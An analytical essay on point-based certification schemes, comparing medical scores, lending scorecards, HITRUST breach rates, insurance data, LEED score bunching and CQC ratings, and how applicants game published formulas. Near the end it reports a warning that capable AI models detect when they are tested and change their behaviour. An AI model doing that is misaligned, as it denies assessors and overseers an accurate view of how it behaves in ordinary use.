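Many point scores in medicine are based on what happened to patients. CURB-65, which Wei Shen Lim and colleagues published in 2003, gives a patient with pneumonia one point for each of five signs: confusion, high urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. The researchers chose these signs because they predicted death in hospital data. Fewer than 1% of patients with no points died within 30days, compared with 17% of those with three points and 57% of those with five. Equal weights let a doctor add up the score at the bedside, and the total still corresponds to a known risk of death, whereas a total of 80% in a certification scheme has no known link to later outcomes.

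Lenders usually prefer unequal weights. An analyst takes past loans and estimates how much each fact about a borrower multiplied the odds of default. Odds multiply and points add, so the analyst converts one into the other with logarithms. If 20 points stand for a doubling of the odds, a fact that multiplies them by $m$ is worth

$$20\log_2 m$$

points. A fact that doubles the odds costs the borrower 20 points, and one that quadruples them costs 40.

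This method would give a certifier a pass mark as well as weights. Suppose records showed that a provider with every control had odds of 1 to 76 of a serious incident within a year, and that skipping tests before release quadrupled them. A provider that skipped the tests would lose 40 points, and its odds would rise to 1 to 19, a 5% chance. An owner willing to accept at most a 5% chance would pass providers that lost no more than 40 points. Adding the points would still assume that a gap multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else is missing, but the owner could check that assumption against the records too.

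A committee that settles on point values of 5, 3 and 1 has no such check. Its members may know a lot about security, but they can't learn from incidents that a 3 should have been a 4, because nobody specified what a 3 predicts.

Few certifiers could fit their weights to outcomes yet. A common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten bad outcomes per input, so a scheme with 18 controls would need about 180 incidents. If 0.38% of certificate holders had an incident each year, which is HITRUST's latest breach rate, the scheme would have to track about 4,700 holders for ten years to record that many. Until a scheme has that much data, its owner has little reason to think that elaborate weights predict better than equal ones.

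Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. A certifier would have the same problem, since it can usually follow only the providers it certified. To find out whether its pass mark is too strict, it would need incident reports from some of the providers it turned away.

### HITRUST's breach rates

The outcome data closest to AI certification are about HITRUST's general security certificates. HITRUST (2024) announced a breach rate of 0.64% in its first annual report on the subject. HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of certified environments that reported a breach as 0.64% in both 2022 and 2023, 0.59% in 2024 and 0.38% in 2025.

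HITRUST also gives a combined figure of 0.56% for the four years, but this is the average of the annual rates, so it is best read as a yearly risk. An environment certified for all four years would have had about a 2.2% chance of reporting a breach in that time.

The denominator is certified environments, which can be much smaller than the companies that own them, so a breach elsewhere in the company doesn't count. HITRUST doesn't give the number of environments alongside the rates, so a reader can't tell whether the fall from 0.59% to 0.38% is more than luck. Chance could easily explain a fall from about six breaches to four among 1,000 environments, but it would seldom produce a fall from 59 to 38 among 10,000.

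HITRUST learns of breaches from certificate holders, whose contracts oblige them to report, from assessors, who must ask r2 holders about breaches after a year, and from its own staff, who watch public sources. These rules are sensible, but a holder that reports a breach draws attention to its own certificate, and some breaches go unnoticed for months. In Brand Stories Podcasts' *The Proof Is in the Posture*, a promotional interview, HITRUST's head of quality described the successes as customers who "had not reported a breach to us". That description is more accurate than the "breach-free" label on HITRUST's chart.

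For comparison, HITRUST cites four surveys in which 40 to 47% of companies said they had suffered a breach. These rates are far higher than 0.38%, but they are for whole companies. One of the surveys, by the British government, counts attacks as well as breaches. Another may count breaches from any year, since HITRUST mentions no time limit. Dividing 43% by 0.38% would therefore not show how much a certificate reduces the risk of a breach.

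Even with matching definitions, the comparison would have a selection problem. Companies that pay for a demanding certificate probably spend more on security anyway, and those that applied and failed are not in the figures. A fairer test would follow similar companies with and without certificates, or the same companies before and after certification.

HITRUST also checked the 50 largest health data breaches reported to the US health department in 2025 and found that none had occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how common certification is. If certification had no effect and 1% of the environments at risk were certified, there would be a 61% chance that none of the 50 breaches occurred in a certified one. If 10% were certified, the chance would be 0.5%.

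The more serious limit on using HITRUST's record to test whether scores predict breaches is that most holders score about the same. The average r2 score in 2025 was 74.18, and an applicant that leaves out the optional levels can get at most 75. The average i1 score was 98.55 out of 100. HITRUST's good record therefore comes mostly from companies that had nearly everything in place. It is weak evidence that an r2 holder with 62 or an i1 holder with 83 is safe, because few holders seem to score that low. HITRUST could help by publishing separate breach rates for low and high scorers, which should be fairly easy with its central database of assessments.

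TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* reports that the requirements for HITRUST's AI certificate covered more than 97% of the AI attack techniques HITRUST observed. A technique counts as covered if the requirements include something relevant to it, so the figure doesn't measure whether certificate holders suffered fewer successful attacks.

No AI certification scheme appears to have published incident rates for its holders, let alone rates by score, partly because AI certificates are new. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, add that most AI assurance tests a model's outputs before release, and that few people monitor what happens to users later. They point out that the United States has a standard, mandatory channel for reporting aviation accidents but none for AI failures. They want a new kind of certificate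 based on outcomes. Their complaint about the missing data is fair, but their paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, so they aren't neutral about the remedy.

### Insurance claims

Insurers are better placed than certifiers to learn about incidents, because customers have to report an incident to be paid for it. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that used automated tools to keep their systems on secure settings were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. Even companies that used multi-factor login widely were only about 1.4 times less likely to have one. On a lender's points scale, secure settings would be worth about 50 points and multi-factor login about 10, although many committees would have ranked multi-factor login higher.

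These figures can't be added directly into a weighted total. The broker looked at controls one at a time. A company that manages its settings well probably does much else well too, so adding the points would count the same carefulness several times. The companies also supplied the answers themselves.

Some insurers scan customers' systems from outside to check them directly. The cyber insurer Coalition reported that policyholders with one type of Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. A committee writing a general list of controls a few years earlier could hardly have known to ask about that device.

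AI agents may soon generate similar records. Bramwell (2026) reported on 19 October, in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, that the accountants' body AICPA and AIUC were offering what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. AIUC's business also includes insurance for agents. If it linked its quarterly test results to later claims, it could find out whether agents that do badly in tests cost more in claims, and which requirements matter most.

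Testing whether certified agents lead to fewer insurance claims would take a lot of policies. Suppose 2% of uncertified agents and 1% of certified ones lead to a claim each year. An analyst would need about 2,300 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. The insurer would also have to cover some agents that fail the standard, for comparison. It should keep the result of every test, not just the overall pass, so that analysts can check whether near misses were riskier than clean results. Claims would still leave out harms that the policy excludes, including many to people other than the customer.

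### Green buildings just above the line

LEED, the best-known American certificate for green buildings, has awarded levels by adding up points for long enough that researchers have studied how builders respond. In *Performance or Marketing Benefits?*, Matisoff, Noonan and Mazzolini (2014) examined 5,238 new buildings under versions of LEED with 69 possible points. Those versions required 26 points for the basic certificate, 33 for Silver, 39 for Gold and 52 for Platinum.

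| Award | Buildings one point short | Buildings exactly at the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | 66 | 494 |
| Gold | 48 | 523 |
| Platinum | 1 | 65 |

About a quarter of buildings had exactly the minimum score for the award they received, and only 2% were one point short of the next award. Matisoff and colleagues found no similar jump in the number of buildings at 43 points, which is not the minimum for any award.

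They estimate that 15 to 20% of the buildings scored higher than they would have without the awards, and conclude that the awards make buildings greener. This is probably true of some buildings, but their smooth curve, which estimates how many buildings would have had each score without awards, also predicts more buildings in the low and middle forties than there were. At 42 points, it predicts 383 buildings, but there were only 258. Some owners may have moved up from 38 to reach Gold, while others who would have gone further may have stopped at 39 or 40 because extra points brought no extra award. The scores alone can't show how many owners did each.

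Bunching also means that many LEED buildings would lose their level if they lost a single credit, and the simulations that builders use to claim energy credits are less precise than the steps between the credits. Gabe, in *Market Implications of Operational Performance Variability*, estimates that about a third of LEED buildings are probably misrepresented to the market once someone measures their energy use.

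Two studies of energy bills also found no clear savings from LEED certification. *Does LEED Certification Save Energy?* (Clay, Severnini and Sun, 2021) compared 60 renovated federal buildings that earned LEED certificates with similar uncertified ones. The certified buildings used 3% less energy than expected, but the margin of error ran from 12% less to 6% more. An earlier study of commercial buildings in Phoenix, which the paper cites, found no effect. Smart Cities Dive reports that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, disagreed and pointed to completed projects that became 22% more efficient. That figure compares buildings before and after their upgrades, and Clay and colleagues found that federal buildings without LEED had also been improving.

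The energy part of the score predicted energy use much better than the certificate did. Among the certified buildings, an energy score one standard deviation higher went with 12.6% lower energy use. Higher water scores went with worse energy performance, possibly because money spent on saving water was no longer available for saving energy. Wainer's and Dawes's reassurance about weights fails here, because under a fixed budget raising one input can lower another, and then the weights matter a great deal. LEED has aims other than saving energy, and it may still meet those even if the certificate is only weakly linked to energy bills. But for a buyer who cares about one outcome, the score for that outcome is more useful than the certificate.

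Builders sometimes reach a higher level by adding useful features. *For what it's worth* (Flowers, Matisoff and Noonan, 2018) found that those upgrading to the highest levels were more likely to choose features that also benefit the owner, such as energy savings. The harm done by bunching therefore depends on which features earn the last few points.

### England's care ratings

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and social care in England, tried adding up scores for inspectors' findings and then decided to stop. Its inspectors ask whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well-led. The framework it began using in late 2023 divided these five questions into 34 "quality statements", and inspectors could use up to six kinds of evidence for each.

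CQC's *Assessing quality and performance* explains the calculation. An inspector scored each kind of evidence from 1, for significant shortfalls, to 4, for an exceptional standard. The scores for a statement were added with equal weights and divided by the maximum, and the percentage was turned back into a score from 1 to 4. The same steps then combined the statements into a rating for the question:

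| Percentage | Score for a statement | Rating for a question |
|---|---|---|
| 25–38% | 1 | Inadequate |
| 39–62% | 2 | Requires improvement |
| 63–87% | 3 | Good |
| 88% or more | 4 | Outstanding |

In CQC's example, a service had shortfalls on three of the eight statements about safety. Its scores totalled 21 of 32, or 65.6%, and it was rated "good". A service with exceptional scores on three statements and shortfalls on the other five would have scored 22 and also been rated "good".

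CQC had a rule against hiding poor quality in this way. If any statement scored 1, the question could be rated no higher than "requires improvement". But rounding could hide a 1 for one kind of evidence before the rule applied. Suppose the four kinds of evidence for a statement scored 4, 3, 3 and 1. They add up to 11 out of 16, or 69%, which gave the statement a 3. If all eight safety statements had scores like these, the service would have been rated "good" for safety, with 75%, even though inspectors had found significant shortfalls eight times.

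Sir Mike Richards, a former chief inspector of hospitals, reviewed the framework for CQC (2024) after 1,379 inspections. The staff he consulted expressed virtually no support for scoring evidence, and someone called it a "pseudoscience". He counted more than 96 adult social care services, about a tenth of those assessed, that were rated "good" despite breaching the regulations. Under the previous method, a breach of a fundamental standard ruled out a "good" rating, so adding up scores had in effect removed that veto.

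Richards also objected to giving every kind of evidence equal weight. Patients of Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon, and Harold Shipman, a family doctor, at first reported good experiences of care that turned out to be disastrous. High marks for patients' experience can't make up for such harmful results. CQC also mixed new scores with old ones, some several years out of date, which could make it impossible to raise a rating even when a service had improved.

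CQC dropped the sums in stages. According to Care Support West's *Rebuilding CQC programme*, it stopped scoring separate kinds of evidence on 2 December 2024 and scored only the statements. It then proposed to abolish scoring altogether. CQC received 1,703 responses to its plans, according to its *Our initial response to our public consultation* (2026), and its *Our March update* reports support for ending the scores. CMS's *Resetting the CQC* says that under the replacement, inspectors weigh the evidence for each question and choose a rating directly, using published descriptions of each rating. The pilots are scheduled for June to October 2026 and the final evaluation for November, according to Wired-Gov's *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026).

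The change may not make the ratings more accurate. Dawes recounts a study in which doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula based on details they had recorded did. Inspectors may likewise be better at spotting shortfalls than at combining them. Richards relied mostly on the experience of staff, which is good evidence that the sums produced absurd ratings, but not of which method better predicts harm to patients. CQC could find out by having some inspectors record scores privately during the pilots, then comparing the ratings from both methods with what later happens to patients.

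### Buying the cheapest points

Once applicants know a formula, they can work out the cheapest way to earn the points they need. Suppose a provider has 24 of the 40 points in the 18-control scheme and needs eight more to pass. It lacks testing before release, two high controls and five low ones. Testing would cost $300,000 and prevent $2 million of expected harm a year. Each high control would cost $45,000 and prevent $100,000 a year, and each low control would cost $6,000 and prevent $2,000 a year.

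| Purchase | Points gained | Cost | Harm prevented each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One high control and five low ones | 8 | $75,000 | $110,000 |
| Two high controls and two low ones | 8 | $102,000 | $204,000 |
| Testing and three low controls | 8 | $318,000 | $2,006,000 |

All three purchases earn the certificate with exactly 80%. The first is the cheapest, so a provider that cares only about the certificate will choose it and keep releasing models without testing them. It might choose differently if it bore all the harm itself.

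Earning a point costs $6,000 through a low control, $15,000 through a high one and $60,000 through testing. The owner would have to raise testing's weight from 5 to 50 to make it as cheap per point as the low controls, so requiring testing outright would be simpler.

Buying points also weakens any link between the total and later outcomes. A complete set of low controls might once have suggested a careful provider, but when consultants start selling the set for $30,000, it mostly shows that the provider bought it. An owner who fitted the weights to old records would have to keep refitting them as applicants adapted.

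Keeping the weights secret makes this harder. Lenders keep theirs partly secret, but their customers don't use the score to judge anyone else. Buyers rely on a certificate to judge a system, so they need to know what it required. Secrecy is also difficult for a public body to defend. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 26th July 2024* (2024) records that the Health Secretary asked CQC to be more open about its ratings. The weights may not stay secret either, because an applicant that fixes one control, reapplies and sees its total rise by 12.5 points has learned that control's weight.

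Audits work well against faked controls. Suppose the provider could fake the five low controls with $2,000 of paperwork, which would save it $28,000, and the certificate is worth $500,000 to it. If it would lose the certificate when caught, a 6% chance of discovery creates an expected loss of $30,000, more than it saves by faking. But audits don't deter a provider from installing the five controls and skipping the testing, because the rules allow it.

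Changing the tests helps most where an assessor measures performance directly. If a provider knows which attacks the assessor will try on its AI agent, it can block those and leave similar ones open. A scheme can publish the kinds of attack it tests for and write new examples each time, so that the easiest way to pass is to resist all attacks of those kinds. But Papakonstantinou and colleagues warn that the most capable models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so assessors also need evidence from ordinary use.

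New tests may be easier or harder than old ones, so scores from different years are difficult to compare. Examiners deal with this by keeping some questions secret and reusing them in later tests. A certifier could do the same with attacks, as long as it replaces any that leak.
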